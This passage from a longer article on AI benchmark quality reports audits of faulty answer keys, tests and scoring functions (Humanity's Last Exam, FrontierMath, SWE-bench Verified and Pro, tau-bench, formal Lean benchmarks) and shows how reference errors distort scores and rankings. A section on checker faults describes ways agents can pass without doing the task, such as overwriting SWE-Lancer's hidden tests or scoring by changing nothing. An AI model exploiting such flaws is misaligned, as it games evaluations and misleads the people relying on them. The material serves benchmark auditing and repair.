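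The accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 rose from 14.4 to 52.5 percent on the text-only items whose question or answer had changed, and from 33.4 to 43.3 percent on the full text-only exam. If the gain on the full exam came entirely from the repaired items, they made up about 26 percent of the exam. Most of the other models' results give nearly the same figure. The 26 percent figure is close to FutureHouse's estimate, although it covers all subjects and includes faulty questions as well as faulty answers.

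The ranking of the seven models hardly changed. Google's Gemini 3 Pro stayed first, with 40.4 percent before the repairs and 48.2 percent after, and Grok 4.1 stayed last. The only change was that two models that had tied at 30.0 percent ended up 0.6 points apart. The gains may be slightly overstated, because the team found suspect items partly by looking at model answers and so was less likely to notice a wrong key that the models agreed with.

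### How a difficulty filter concentrates wrong keys

FutureHouse blamed the exam's incentives, which pushed contributors towards questions that models would fail. Selecting for such questions can produce a high error rate even if contributors are careful. Suppose they submit 10,000 questions and 3 percent have a wrong key. The organisers keep only the questions that current models fail, and models fail 10 percent of those with correct keys.

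Of the 9,700 sound questions, the models answer 8,730 correctly, so the organisers discard those and keep 970. They keep nearly all of the 300 questions with wrong keys, because a model that gives the right answer does not match the key and appears to have failed. The final set has 1,270 questions, and 300 of them, or about 24 percent, have wrong keys. In general, if e is the share of candidates with wrong keys and f is the share of sound questions that models fail, the share of wrong keys in the final set is

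e / (e + (1 − e) × f)

With e = 0.03 and f = 0.10, this is 0.03 / (0.03 + 0.97 × 0.10), or 0.236. The problem gets worse as the models used for filtering improve:

| Sound questions that models fail | Wrong keys in the final set |
|---|---|
| 50% | 6% |
| 10% | 24% |
| 5% | 38% |
| 2% | 61% |

The filter removes some questions with wrong keys, because a model may make the same mistake as the question's author or pick the wrong option by luck. If models matched the wrong key on a fifth of those 300 questions, the share of wrong keys in the final set would be 20 percent instead of 24. Human review after the filter matters more, but to bring that share back to 3 percent, reviewers would have to find 270 of the 300 wrong keys without discarding any sound questions. Reviewers who spend a few minutes on each question are unlikely to manage that.

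Of the exams in this section, Humanity's Last Exam used such a filter. If its models failed 10 percent of sound questions and review removed nothing, errors in only about 2 percent of submissions would produce a final error rate of 18 percent, and errors in about 4 percent would produce a rate of 29 percent. The real failure rate may have been quite different, but the calculation shows that competent contributors can still produce a bad answer key. MMLU, which students compiled from existing questions without this kind of filter, has a much lower estimated error rate.

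### FrontierMath

FrontierMath shows that an answer key can be badly wrong even when problems are not selected because current models fail them. The research group Epoch AI built it with more than 60 mathematicians, who wrote new problems that typically take a specialist hours or days. Each answer is a large number or a complicated mathematical object that a program can check, and a guess has less than a 1 percent chance of being right. *FrontierMath* (Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson, 2024) lists novelty, resistance to guessing and review by other mathematicians among the safeguards, but not failure by current models.

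Epoch AI published several estimates of the error rate over the next 19 months:

| Date | Basis | Share of problems with errors |
|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Second expert review of a random sample | About 5% |
| October 2025 | Epoch AI's original estimate, as restated that month | 7% |
| October 2025 | Errors known but not yet corrected | 2% |
| May 2026 | AI-assisted review, before human checks were complete | About 33% |
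| June 2026 | Finished audit | 42% |

The two October figures come from Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* (2025), which used 10 percent as a cautious allowance. The May figure comes from a notice on Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that described the flagged errors as fatal and most of the flags as probably valid. According to *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, Epoch AI corrected 135 problems on June 12, 2026 and removed 12 more, leaving 338 of the original 350. It corrected or removed a smaller share of the hardest problems, called Tier 4 (19 of 50, or 38 percent), than of those in Tiers 1–3 (128 of 300, or 43 percent).

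Epoch AI has called the errors "small but critical", which may help explain why mathematicians missed so many. One slip in a long calculation changes the final number, and a reviewer who checks only the main idea of a solution can miss it. The errors probably also went unnoticed because no good independent solver existed in 2024. The best models then solved less than 2 percent of the problems, so Epoch AI could learn almost nothing about the key from answers that disagreed with it. By 2026 the best models could solve many of the problems, and a mismatch had become a reason to check the key again.

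Some faults were known before the full audit. The change log of Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* describes an error in the grading program for one Tier 4 problem in January 2026. Five versions of OpenAI's models had solved the problem but received no credit. A separate public problem had an error in its statement, and several models had correctly answered the problem as written, but its author had intended a different answer.

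The faulty keys had also affected forecasts. In October 2025, Epoch AI found that 57 percent of the Tier 1–3 problems had been solved at least once by some model. It guessed that this share would level off below 70 percent with repeated runs, allowed 10 percent for errors, and concluded that about 20 percent of the problems were probably beyond the models of the time. The later audit found faults in more than 40 percent of these problems. Faulty problems could therefore account for all of the remaining 30 percent, and errors in the key explain at least part of the models' apparent limit. But models may have solved some of the faulty problems, so the audit does not prove that they could solve every sound one.

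Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that all models scored higher on the corrected version, while their rankings stayed similar. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 led with 87 percent on Tiers 1–3 and 88 percent on Tier 4. On the old version, GPT-5.5 Pro scored 52.4 and 39.6 percent, the best of the six models in OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5*. Fable 5 was a newer model, so the corrections explain only part of that difference. On Humanity's Last Exam, too, scores changed a lot with very little change in the rankings. A later section explains when errors lower every score and when they change the rankings.

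LLM Reference's *FrontierMath Tier 4* records that by late September, a version of OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol had scored 100 percent on the private Tier 4 problems in a run by Epoch AI. The perfect score very probably also confirms the answer key, since guessing almost never works on these problems. The confirmation is weaker because AI helped with the audit and models can share mistakes, and because OpenAI funded the benchmark and had exclusive access to some of its problems.

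A newer benchmark from Epoch AI has no expert-written answers. *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes 68 problems that were still open in August 2026, so nobody could have written a key. A mathematician chose the problems, and each has a formal statement in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. A model has to prove or disprove the formal statement, though that statement could misstate the original problem.

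## Tests and scoring programs as the reference

FrontierMath Erdős needs no answer key because a program can check any proof that a model submits. Most programming and agent benchmarks also use a program, or checker, to decide whether an output passes. Checkers suit tasks with many acceptable answers. For example, no answer key could list every way to fix a bug, but a checker can run any proposed fix and test what it does.

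SWE-bench, a benchmark from 2023, tests whether a model can repair real software. Each problem pairs an issue (a bug report or feature request) from the code-sharing site GitHub with the code change a programmer wrote to resolve it. The model receives the issue and the code from before the change, but not the tests. As OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains, the checker then runs two sets of tests on the model's version. One set fails on the old code and should pass after a correct fix. The other set passes before and after a correct fix, and shows whether the model has broken something else. The model gets credit only if every test passes.

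Other checkers compare the final state of an environment with the state that a correct solution would produce. In τ-bench, an agent serves the customers of an airline or a shop, and a language model plays the customer. *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable* (Chen, 2026) describes the benchmark's checker, which compares the company's database after the conversation with the database that a reference list of actions would have produced, and looks for required text in the agent's replies. The agent can reach that final state through any sequence of actions.

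### Rejecting correct work and accepting incorrect work

Suppose the task is to write a function, `unique`, that returns the items of a list without repeats. A hidden test requires `unique([3, 1, 3])` to equal `[3, 1]`. The task did not mention order, so a program that returns `[1, 3]` does what was asked, but it fails the test. In Barr and colleagues' terms, the test is incomplete.

A checker can also be unsound, meaning that it accepts incorrect programs. Suppose the only test requires `unique([1, 1, 2])` to equal `[1, 2]`. A program that removes an item only when it equals the one before it will pass, but it wrongly leaves `[1, 2, 1]` unchanged.

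Adding tests makes it harder for wrong programs to pass, but each new test may require something the task description doesn't state. Incorrect failures are easier to notice than incorrect passes, because developers often investigate when a strong model fails, but few people examine a pass.

### OpenAI's audits of two coding benchmarks

SWE-bench Verified is itself a cleaned-up version of SWE-bench. In 2024, OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 SWE-bench problems, with three engineers on each, and kept 500. Over the six months to February 2026, the best score rose only from 74.9 to 80.9 percent, and OpenAI investigated whether the models or the benchmark caused the remaining failures.

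It examined the 138 problems that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and another team rechecked every fault they reported. They found material faults in 59.4 percent of the problems, or 82 of them:

- In 35.5 percent, the tests enforced particular details of the implementation. One task, from the code-checking tool pylint, asked for better use of type hints in diagrams. The tests imported a function named `get_annotation`, which the task never mentioned, so a working solution with a different function name failed immediately.
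- In 18.8 percent, the tests checked for features that the task did not describe. A programmer had fixed three problems with one function in the mathematics library SymPy, and the tests covered all three, but the task described only one.
- The remaining 5.1 percent had other faults.

The 59.4 percent figure applies only to the problems OpenAI audited, which were ones a strong model often failed. OpenAI did not audit the other 362. The 82 faulty problems make up 16.4 percent of the full benchmark. If no model could pass them, the highest possible score would be 83.6 percent, 2.7 points above the 80.9 percent models had already reached. OpenAI's other reason for dropping the benchmark was training-data contamination, which had probably helped models pass some of the faulty problems.

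Auditing only the problems that a model fails is also a poor way to find tests that accept wrong code, because the model usually passes those tests. Other evidence suggests SWE-bench Verified has such tests too. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, cite an analysis in which agents passed 5.2 percent of its tasks without a correct fix.

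OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-Bench Pro, which has longer and more realistic tasks. The best pass rate on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3 to 80.3 percent in eight months. In July 2026, OpenAI published an audit of this benchmark as well, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automated filter examined the instructions, the tests and models' attempts, and flagged 286 tasks as possibly broken. Two reviews of those tasks then ran in parallel.

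In one review, AI agents inspected each task's code, ran its tests and studied how models had failed. They repeated this several times per task, and a researcher made the final judgement. This review classed 200 tasks as broken, or 27.4 percent of the benchmark. In the other, five experienced engineers reviewed each task. They formed an opinion from the task description, the tests and the original programmer's solution before they looked at the automated analysis. They classed 249 tasks as broken, or 34.1 percent. OpenAI put the overall share at about 30 percent and named four main faults:

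| Fault | Consequence |
|---|---|
| Overly strict tests | Correct code fails because it lacks a detail that the task did not specify |
| Underspecified task | Correct code fails because the tests enforce a requirement that the model could not reasonably infer |
| Low-coverage tests | An incomplete fix passes |
| Misleading task | The description points towards the wrong behaviour or contradicts the tests |

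The two reviews differed most on how many tasks had low-coverage tests. Low coverage was the engineers' most common label for 9.4 percent of the benchmark's tasks, compared with 4.1 percent in the agents' review. Both reviews may have missed broken tasks, since neither covered the 445 tasks that the filter had not flagged.

Models can pass broken tasks. If 27.4 percent of the tasks were broken and the best model passed 80.3 percent, it must have passed broken tasks amounting to at least 7.7 percent of the benchmark. The model may have submitted an incomplete fix that the tests accepted, or happened to meet a requirement that the task left out. Removing the broken tasks could therefore raise or lower a score.

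OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of SWE-Bench Pro and attributed many of the benchmark's faults to its source material. Programmers write the tests in a code change to confirm that particular change, and they often settle the requirements in long discussions that the task description omits. OpenAI now favours benchmarks that experienced developers write specifically for testing models.

### A scoring function that changed the database

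Chen's study, published in October 2026, tested τ-bench's scoring function as software. The function computes a hash, a short fingerprint of the data, from the database as the agent left it. It then resets the database, carries out the reference actions and computes a second hash. If the hashes match, the agent passes the database part of the check.

This gives the correct verdict, but the function never restores the agent's version of the database. τ-bench's runner, the program that conducts the test, is unaffected because it uses that verdict and does not read the database again. But Chen's evaluation software scored each conversation separately after it had ended. By then the database held the reference solution, so the software compared the reference solution with itself. An agent that changed nothing and said goodbye would pass the database check. Chen attributes the unsafe side effect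 to the benchmark and the late scoring to the study's own software, and does not claim that τ-bench's runner inflates success rates.

The study had 4,320 recorded conversations in which four agents worked on 30 shop tasks with different simulated customers. Chen could not reproduce them exactly because the provider offered neither fixed model versions nor a way to control the models' randomness. Instead, Chen replayed the agents' recorded actions on a clean database and scored the results. The number of database passes fell from 4,194 to 2,883, and overall success fell from 94.3 to 65.5 percent. The drop ranged from 24 to 34 points across agents, enough to change their ranking.

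Two checks give good evidence that the replay was accurate. All 33,402 responses from the simulated company's tools matched the original records character for character. The replay also gave the same labels as before to all 137 conversations that had stopped at a step limit and so had never triggered the faulty reset.

Chen also developed eight checks for scoring functions. Five are invariants, meaning conditions that should hold for any task, and three are controls, for which the correct verdict is known in advance:

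| Type | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Invariant | Scoring does not change the state it grades |
| Invariant | Scoring twice gives the same verdict and leaves the same state |
| Invariant | The order in which conversations are scored does not affect the verdicts |
| Invariant | If scoring crashes, the function restores the state and reports the error |
| Invariant | After the session ends, the environment still holds the state that the agent left |
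| Control | An agent fails if it does nothing, or gives the required replies without making the required changes |
| Control | The reference solution passes |
| Control | An accepted alternative spelling of a required reply passes |

The invariants and controls catch different faults. A function that passes every agent may satisfy all the invariants by leaving the database untouched, but it will fail the do-nothing control. The τ-bench function returns the right verdict when called once, but violates the invariant that the agent's final state should persist after the session ends.

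To measure what the checks could detect, Chen introduced seven classes of defect into scoring functions. One class made the function pass agents that should have failed, and another made it ignore the database. Chen made 21 variants and tried each on τ-bench's shop and airline tasks and on an artificial set of tasks. In 57 of the 63 combinations, the defect measurably changed the function's behaviour, and the checks detected 54 of those. They caught at least one variant from every class and raised no false alarms on the repaired function.

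The three misses came from the same variant on each set of tasks. That variant hid its crashes, so the crash check had nothing to examine and returned "not applicable". Chen designed all the defects, so the detection rate may not hold for defects that arise naturally. The method also failed to transfer to a second benchmark, because outside software could not reconstruct the correct final state there.

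### Checker faults in other agent benchmarks

In 2025, Zhu and colleagues checked whether a pass on each of ten widely used agent benchmarks meant that the agent had completed the task, a property they call outcome validity. They found faults in seven of the benchmarks. The table includes some of their findings, along with CVE-Bench, a cybersecurity benchmark they corrected separately.

| Benchmark | Fault | Effect |
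|---|---|---|
| τ-bench, airline tasks | 38 percent of the tasks are deliberately impossible, and an agent passes them if the database is unchanged | An agent that does nothing scores 38 percent |
| SWE-Lancer | Agents can overwrite the hidden tests | An agent could score 100 percent without solving any task |
| KernelBench | Random test inputs vary in value but not in shape or memory layout | Measured correctness is about 31 points too high |
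| CVE-Bench | The checker looks for a delay command in the database log, whether or not the command ran | Measured success is 32.5 points too high |
| OSWorld, Chrome tasks | Websites changed after the benchmark's release, which broke 13 of 46 tasks | One leading agent's score is 28 points too low |

The τ-bench fault is separate from the one Chen found. When a customer asks to change a non-refundable ticket, a competent agent looks up the rule and refuses, which leaves the database unchanged. An agent that ignores the customer also leaves it unchanged, so a score based on the database's state is the same for both. By this measure, an agent that did nothing outperformed one built on OpenAI's GPT-4o, which scored 35 percent.

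SWE-Lancer kept its tests in a password-protected archive, but an agent could replace the files inside without the password, for example with a test that only checked whether 1 equals 1. The 100 percent in the table is the score a cheating agent could obtain, and does not imply that any published result came from cheating.

KernelBench tests programs for graphics chips by comparing their outputs with those of a trusted program on random inputs. An incorrect program can pass if the inputs are poorly chosen. For example, the common function ReLU returns zero for every negative number and leaves positive numbers unchanged, so a program that always returned zero would pass if all the test inputs were negative.

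### Formal proof and the statement it proves

Formal proof is the strictest kind of checker. A few tests can miss the faulty version of `unique`, but a proof of correctness would rule it out, as with the sorting routine. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) points out that Lean's kernel, the part of the system that verifies proofs, can establish that a proof supports a statement written in Lean, but not that the statement matches the problem people meant to pose. The two can differ because somebody has to translate the problem into Lean and may make a mistake.

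One example comes from CombiBench, a benchmark of combinatorics problems. An early version of one problem needed to state that N was the smallest period of a repeating sequence, meaning the smallest shift that leaves the sequence unchanged. It required that no number below N be a period, but did not exclude zero. Shifting a sequence by zero places never changes it, so zero counted as a period and the problem's assumptions contradicted one another. Any statement follows from a contradiction, so a model could produce a valid proof without doing any of the intended mathematics.

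A mistranslation can also turn a true theorem into a false statement, which no model can prove. Suppose a problem concerns f(1/2), but the translator writes `f 1/2`. Lean parses this as f(1) divided by 2, so the translated statement may be false. In *miniF2F-Lean Revisited*, Ospanov, Farnia and Yousefzadeh (2025) found 16 unprovable statements in miniF2F, a benchmark of 488 competition problems, and attributed them to translation errors such as missing brackets.

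Ammanamanchi and colleagues corrected 20 statements with proven faults and ran two models on the original and corrected statements. The models solved none of the originals, which were unprovable, but one solved three of the corrected statements and the other solved two. Automatic checks on 13 versions of five benchmarks, about 10,000 problems in all, raised 4,833 warnings and produced 398 machine-checked proofs of a fault. These counts aren't error rates, because many problems appear in several versions. About half of the proven faults came from one benchmark, ProverBench, which included axioms (statements that a model may cite without proof).

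Formal statements are often easier than the problems they represent. Ospanov and colleagues found differences between the ordinary and formal versions of more than half of the miniF2F problems. They then tested pairs of models, in which one model translated each problem into Lean and the other tried to prove it. With the best pair, Lean accepted proofs for 77.5 percent of the test problems. The figure fell to 49.2 percent when the researchers gave no credit for valid proofs of statements much easier than the original competition problems.

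Sometimes a translation fails because the original problem is flawed. *Formal Conjectures* (2026), a collection of 7,559 Lean statements from Google DeepMind and other institutions, includes a question by the mathematician Paul Erdős that contributors repeatedly failed to translate. Their attempts revealed that the question lacked several necessary conditions. Contributors have corrected 291 mistranslated statements so far. People review each statement, and contributors also write small test theorems about new definitions. If an easy theorem about a definition is false, the definition is probably wrong.

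The software around the kernel can fail too. Before version 4.20.0, a bug in Lean let one command report success when the proof had not been properly checked. Ammanamanchi and colleagues found the problem in at least three proofs attributed to the model DeepSeek-Prover-V2. Evaluators can guard against such bugs by rechecking proofs with separate programs.

In November 2026, Levent Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers, went through both kinds of check. Several independent programs verified the proof's 17 million lines of Lean, but people still had to confirm that it proved the right theorem. According to the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), experts in Lean and number theory had vetted the formal statement of the hypothesis in Lean's main mathematical library. The communities copied that short statement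 into a separate file and used two independent tools to confirm that Alpöge's theorem matched it exactly.

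## How reference errors distort scores and rankings

Labels, answer keys and checkers all contain mistakes, and how these affect a comparison between models depends on both the error rate and whether the models make the same mistakes. If the models' mistakes are unrelated to the reference's, their scores usually fall and the differences between them shrink, but their order stays the same. If one model tends to make the same mistakes as the reference, it can score higher than a better model.

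### Independent errors

Suppose each item has two possible answers, such as cancer or no cancer. A model's output matches the reference when both are right. It also matches when both are wrong, because there is only one wrong answer to give. Let a be the model's true accuracy and e the share of references that are wrong. If the two kinds of error are independent, both are right with probability a(1 − e) and both are wrong with probability (1 − a)e. Measured accuracy is the sum:

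m = a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e = e + a(1 − 2e)

With 6 percent of the references wrong, a model with a true accuracy of 95 percent scores 89.6 percent, and a model at 90 percent scores 85.2. The gap shrinks from 5 points to 4.4 because the formula multiplies every difference by 1 − 2e, which is 0.88 here. The order stays the same as long as fewer than half of the references are wrong, but the smaller gap is harder to tell from chance. An evaluator needs about 1/0.88², or 1.29, times as many items to detect it as reliably.

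With k options, a wrong answer from the model matches a wrong reference less often. If the reference's mistakes fall evenly on the k − 1 wrong options, the formula becomes

m = a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e / (k − 1)

With four options, the same two models have measured accuracies of 89.4 and 84.8 percent. For open-ended questions, k is very large, so the last term is nearly zero and measured accuracy is close to a(1 − e).

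In *Noisy Early Stopping for Noisy Labels*, Toner and Storkey (2024) gave an equivalent formula for error rates and tested it on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. They changed 36 percent of the labels at random and scored a neural network after each round of training. The network's measured and true accuracies lay almost exactly on the predicted straight line.

### Recorded failures near the ceiling

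A perfect model measures only 1 − e, whatever the number of options. With 6 percent of the references wrong, that is 94 percent, so a hospital that required a score of 95 percent would reject a perfect model. As models approach this ceiling, faults in the reference make up more of their recorded failures. The figures below are for two options and a 6 percent reference error rate:

| True accuracy | Measured accuracy | Failures from model mistakes | Failures from wrong references |
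|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 85.2% | 9.4% of items | 5.4% of items |
| 95% | 89.6% | 4.7% | 5.7% |
| 99% | 93.1% | 0.9% | 5.9% |
| 100% | 94.0% | 0% | 6.0% |

Wrong references cause more than half of the recorded failures once the model's error rate drops below the reference's. At a true accuracy of 99 percent, wrong references cause about 86 percent of the recorded failures. An auditor who examines a strong model's failures should therefore expect many faulty items, even in a fairly clean benchmark.

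An evaluator who knows the reference error rate e can reverse the two-option formula and estimate true accuracy from measured accuracy m as (m − e)/(1 − 2e). The estimate depends heavily on e. For a measured accuracy of 89.6 percent, the estimate is 95 percent if 6 percent of the references are wrong, but 93 percent if 4 percent are.

*Robustness of Accuracy Metric and its Inspirations in Learning with Noisy Labels* (Chen, Ye and colleagues, 2020) proved that 1 − e is also the highest expected accuracy any model can have. This holds when the chance of each labelling mistake depends only on an item's true class and the correct label is still the most common one within each class. If a model scores well above 1 − e on a large test set, either the estimate of e is too high or the model has matched many of the reference's mistakes.

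### When a model shares the reference's errors

A test set of 100 items might have 10 with wrong references. Model A makes 3 mistakes, all on items with correct references. Model B makes 2 mistakes on those items, but it gives the same wrong answer as the reference on 8 of the 10 items with wrong references.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Mistakes on the 90 sound items | 3 | 2 |
| Wrong references reproduced | 0 | 8 |
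| True accuracy | 97% | 90% |
| Measured accuracy | 87% | 96% |

Model A is 7 points better than Model B but appears 9 points worse. Model B also scores above the 90 percent that a perfect model would get.

For items with two possible answers, a short formula describes what happened. If s is the share of items on which a model reproduces a wrong reference, then

m = a − e + 2s

The factor of 2 arises because each of these items lowers true accuracy and raises measured accuracy. The worse model therefore scores higher if its s exceeds the better model's by more than half the true gap. With a true gap of 7 items in 100, reproducing four wrong references would have been enough.

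Models most often share a reference's errors because they were trained on labels made in the same way. Suppose the same doctors grade the training scans and the test scans, and they all mistake a certain kind of lens mark for a lesion. A model that learns to make the same mistake will score better than one that recognises the mark. Models are less likely to pick up random slips, because there is no pattern to learn, but they can still match one if that item and its wrong answer were in their training data. Gema and colleagues suspected this in MMLU's law and logic questions. Shared errors can also arise when a misleading item fools a person and a model in the same way, or when a language model writes the references and a closely related model makes the same mistakes.

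### Errors concentrated in one class

Reference errors can reverse a ranking even if no model has learned them. Suppose 100 of 200 scans show cancer, and the graders missed 20 of the cancers but raised no false alarms. Model A finds every cancer and raises 8 false alarms, so it is right on 192 scans, or 96 percent. Model B raises no false alarms but misses 10 cancers, so it is right on 190, or 95 percent.

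Against the graders' labels, A scores 86 percent, matching on 80 of the cancers and 92 of the healthy scans. If B's misses are unrelated to the graders', B scores 87 percent, matching on 72 of the 90 cancers it found, 2 of the 10 it missed and all 100 healthy scans. B benefits because it and the graders both err by missing cancers. A perfect model would still come first with 90 percent, as Chen and colleagues proved, but their proof does not guarantee that imperfect models are ranked in the right order.

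Toner and Storkey proved that only one pattern of errors keeps the best model ranked first for every possible set of models and data. The errors must be equally likely on every item and fall evenly on every wrong label, and the correct label must stay the most likely. In one experiment with a different pattern, they swapped 42 percent of the labels between paired classes and trained decision trees. The tree with the highest measured accuracy had a true accuracy 18 percent below the best tree's.

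Neural networks did much better in the same study. On the same data, a network's measured and true accuracy peaked at almost the same point in training. Across ten datasets and six training methods, Toner and Storkey stopped training when accuracy on faulty labels stopped improving. In 93 percent of the combinations, the resulting model was about as good as one for which they had used correct labels to decide when to stop. They had no theoretical explanation for why this worked. They also created the label errors artificially and compared only successive versions of a single network. Those versions probably differ less in their mistakes than models from rival developers do.

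### Label errors in ten test sets

*Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller, 2021) reported naturally occurring label errors in ten widely used image, text and audio datasets. An algorithm called confident learning flagged suspect labels, and five crowd workers reviewed each flagged item, except in the two largest datasets, where they reviewed only a sample. A label counted as wrong if fewer than three workers agreed with it. By this rule about half of the suspect labels were wrong, which put the average error rate at 3.3 percent or more. The rate ranged from 0.15 percent in MNIST to about 10 percent in QuickDraw, a collection of sketches. ImageNet's validation set had 2,916 wrong labels, or about 6 percent.

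These figures are minimums, because the crowd workers saw only the labels that the algorithm had flagged. Experts who later reviewed 1,000 unflagged ImageNet images found problems with 16 percent of them, which suggests a total closer to 20 percent. More than half of the problem images showed both the labelled object and an object from another category, so the label was incomplete rather than false.

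Removing the errors left the ranking of 34 ImageNet models largely unchanged. But on the 1,428 images for which most workers had agreed on a new label, the ranking against the corrected labels was very different from the ranking against the original ones. NASNet, a large model, fell from first to 29th, and ResNet-18, a much smaller one, rose from last to first. The larger models had matched the wrong labels more often, which suggests they had learned some of the labellers' systematic mistakes.

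Northcutt and colleagues then calculated how common such images would have to be for a smaller model to score higher overall. They simulated noisier datasets by removing correctly labelled images at random, and scored the models against corrected labels. ResNet-50 was ahead of ResNet-18 at the start, when originally mislabelled images made up 2.9 percent of the set, but ResNet-18 overtook it when the share reached 9 percent. On CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten categories, the smaller VGG-11 overtook VGG-19 after the share rose by about 5 percentage points. The original labels tended to favour the larger models at every noise level, so a developer who had only those labels could have chosen the worse model.

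The reversal from last to first is weaker evidence than it looks. No model can match both the original and the corrected label of an image, so a model that scores well against one set of labels tends to score badly against the other. Northcutt and colleagues also used a ResNet-50 model to find the suspect ImageNet labels and offered the workers the label the model predicted as the alternative, which may have favoured related models such as ResNet-18. They could not determine whether the larger models had learned mistakes from their training labels or whether years of choosing designs by test score had favoured models that reproduce such mistakes.

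### A 2026 audit of medical answer keys

A more recent audit also found many faulty items and almost no effect on the overall ranking. *From Small to Large* (Nananukul and Kejriwal, 2026) compared twelve language models on 3,076 questions from four medical benchmarks. Another model, Claude Opus 5.5, then checked 612 of the answer keys without seeing the twelve models' answers. A second reviewer, instructed to defend the published key, examined every key that Claude flagged, and a flag counted only if this reviewer also rejected the key.

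| Questions | Keys checked | Keys flagged |
|---|---|---|
| The four leading models disagreed | 445 | 60 |
| All twelve models missed | 107 | 65 |
| All twelve models answered correctly (random sample) | 60 | 0 |

Of the 125 flagged keys, the audit classed only 22 as wrong and 3 as outdated. The other 100 belonged to questions that were ambiguous or flawed, or that had another equally good answer.

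Removing the 125 questions raised every model's score by two to three points. The order stayed the same, except that two DeepSeek models that had tied at 86.83 percent now scored 89.87 and 89.56. Sixty-five of the removed questions were ones that every model had missed, so dropping them could not change the order. Dropping those 65 alone would raise the leading model's score from 88.3 to about 90.2 percent. Only the other 60 could have changed the ranking, and they evidently gave no model much of an advantage.

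The audit is less informative about wrong keys that match the models' answers. It flagged none of the 60 questions that all twelve models had answered "correctly", but a sample of that size could easily miss an error rate of a few percent. The auditor may also have shared the models' misconceptions. No doctor reviewed the flagged keys. On 94 of the 107 questions that every model missed, at least eight models chose the same answer. Nananukul and Kejriwal point out that this could mean the key is wrong or that models trained on similar text share a mistake.

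The corrections to FrontierMath also raised every model's score and left the ranking similar. But correcting the τ-bench scores changed the agents' ranking, because the fault had given some agents many more undeserved passes than others.

### When noisy labels are enough for ranking

Since independent errors preserve the order of models, a benchmark builder might accept noisier labels in exchange for more items. For tasks with two possible answers, Dorner and Hardt (2024) concluded in *Don't Label Twice* that a builder who wants to find the better of two models should usually collect one label per item and spend the savings on more items.

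Suppose the builder can pay for 1,500 labels from raters who are right 80 percent of the time. The two models' true accuracies differ by 5 points, and the models disagree with each other on 15 percent of the items. The builder can label 1,500 items once, or label 500 items three times and take the majority vote:

| | 1,500 items, one label each | 500 items, three labels each |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the final labels | 80% | 89.6% |
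| Expected measured gap | 3.0 points | 4.0 points |
| Typical random error in the gap | 1.0 point | 1.7 points |
| Chance of ranking the models wrongly | About 0.1% | About 1% |

Majority voting widens the expected gap by about a third, but labeling three times as many items once each reduces the random error by a factor of √3, or about 1.73, which helps more. For a rater accuracy of q, a vote of three multiplies the expected gap by 1 + 2q(1 − q), which is never more than 1.5. Dorner and Hardt proved that single labels work better than any larger odd number of labels per item once the budget is big enough. Their computer search through more than four billion combinations of values found no exception at smaller sizes, but they have not proved the result for every budget.

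Dorner and Hardt's proof assumes, among other things, that the correct label is the one most of the available raters would choose. If an item misleads most raters, the resulting label therefore doesn't count as an error in their analysis, and adding raters or items wouldn't expose the problem.

Another assumption is that, on items where the two models disagree, the labels are at least as accurate when the better model is right as when the worse model is right. The earlier example of models A and B violates this assumption. If their mistakes on sound items don't overlap, only A is right on 10 items, and the reference is correct on just 2 of them. Only B is right on 3 items, and the reference is correct on all 3. Collecting more items of the same kind would make the wrong ranking more certain.

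Collecting several labels per item can help in such a case if the raters' mistakes are random. A majority vote then removes many of the errors that the worse model had matched. The model may have matched them because part of the test set was in its training data.

The advice also assumes that obtaining a new item takes little work compared with labelling it. This may be true of social media posts, but not of research-level mathematics problems, where writing the question is much of the work. There, a second check of an existing answer may be more useful than another problem. Dorner and Hardt also make an exception for evaluators who need to know a model's actual accuracy. They still recommend collecting several labels on a small initial sample, which helps the benchmark's builder find ambiguous instructions before labelling the rest. Whether single labels are also best for tasks with more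 than two answers is an open question.

### Rankings and absolute scores

In *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Hardt argues that the most useful product of a benchmark is its ranking of models, because rankings tend to hold on other datasets while accuracy figures do not. Models rank in much the same order on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Researchers also built ImageNot from noisy web material, making it the same size as ImageNet but otherwise as different as possible. When they trained the main ImageNet-era designs on it from scratch, the designs ranked in the same order as on ImageNet.

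This evidence comes from image models that were trained on the same data within each comparison. Developers of language models choose their own training data and often do not disclose it, so a weaker model may rank higher because it was trained on questions similar to the test's. Hardt suggests fine-tuning every model, meaning training it a little further, on the same task data before the test. This would even out their preparation, but it could also teach all of them the mistakes in that data. Rankings that combine many tasks are also less stable because adding a few weak models can change the order of the strongest ones, depending on how the benchmark combines the tasks.

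Even a reliable ranking doesn't show whether the best model is good enough for a particular use, or how it compares with people. On MedMCQA, one of the benchmarks Nananukul and Kejriwal used, the top model scored 83.8 percent and the published figure for human experts is 90, so they concluded that models had not reached expert level. But all twelve models missed the same 48 of the 1,000 questions. If all 48 had faulty keys, removing them would raise the top score to 88.0 percent. The experts' score might rise too, but calculating by how much would require their answers to each question.

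## Finding errors in a reference

MMLU has about 14,000 questions, and most benchmark builders cannot afford to have experts redo them all. Auditors instead use cheaper methods to flag suspect items, and people review only those. Precision is the share of flagged items that are faulty, and recall is the share of all faulty items that the method flags. Reviewers can measure precision from the flagged items alone, but to measure recall they must also check unflagged items.

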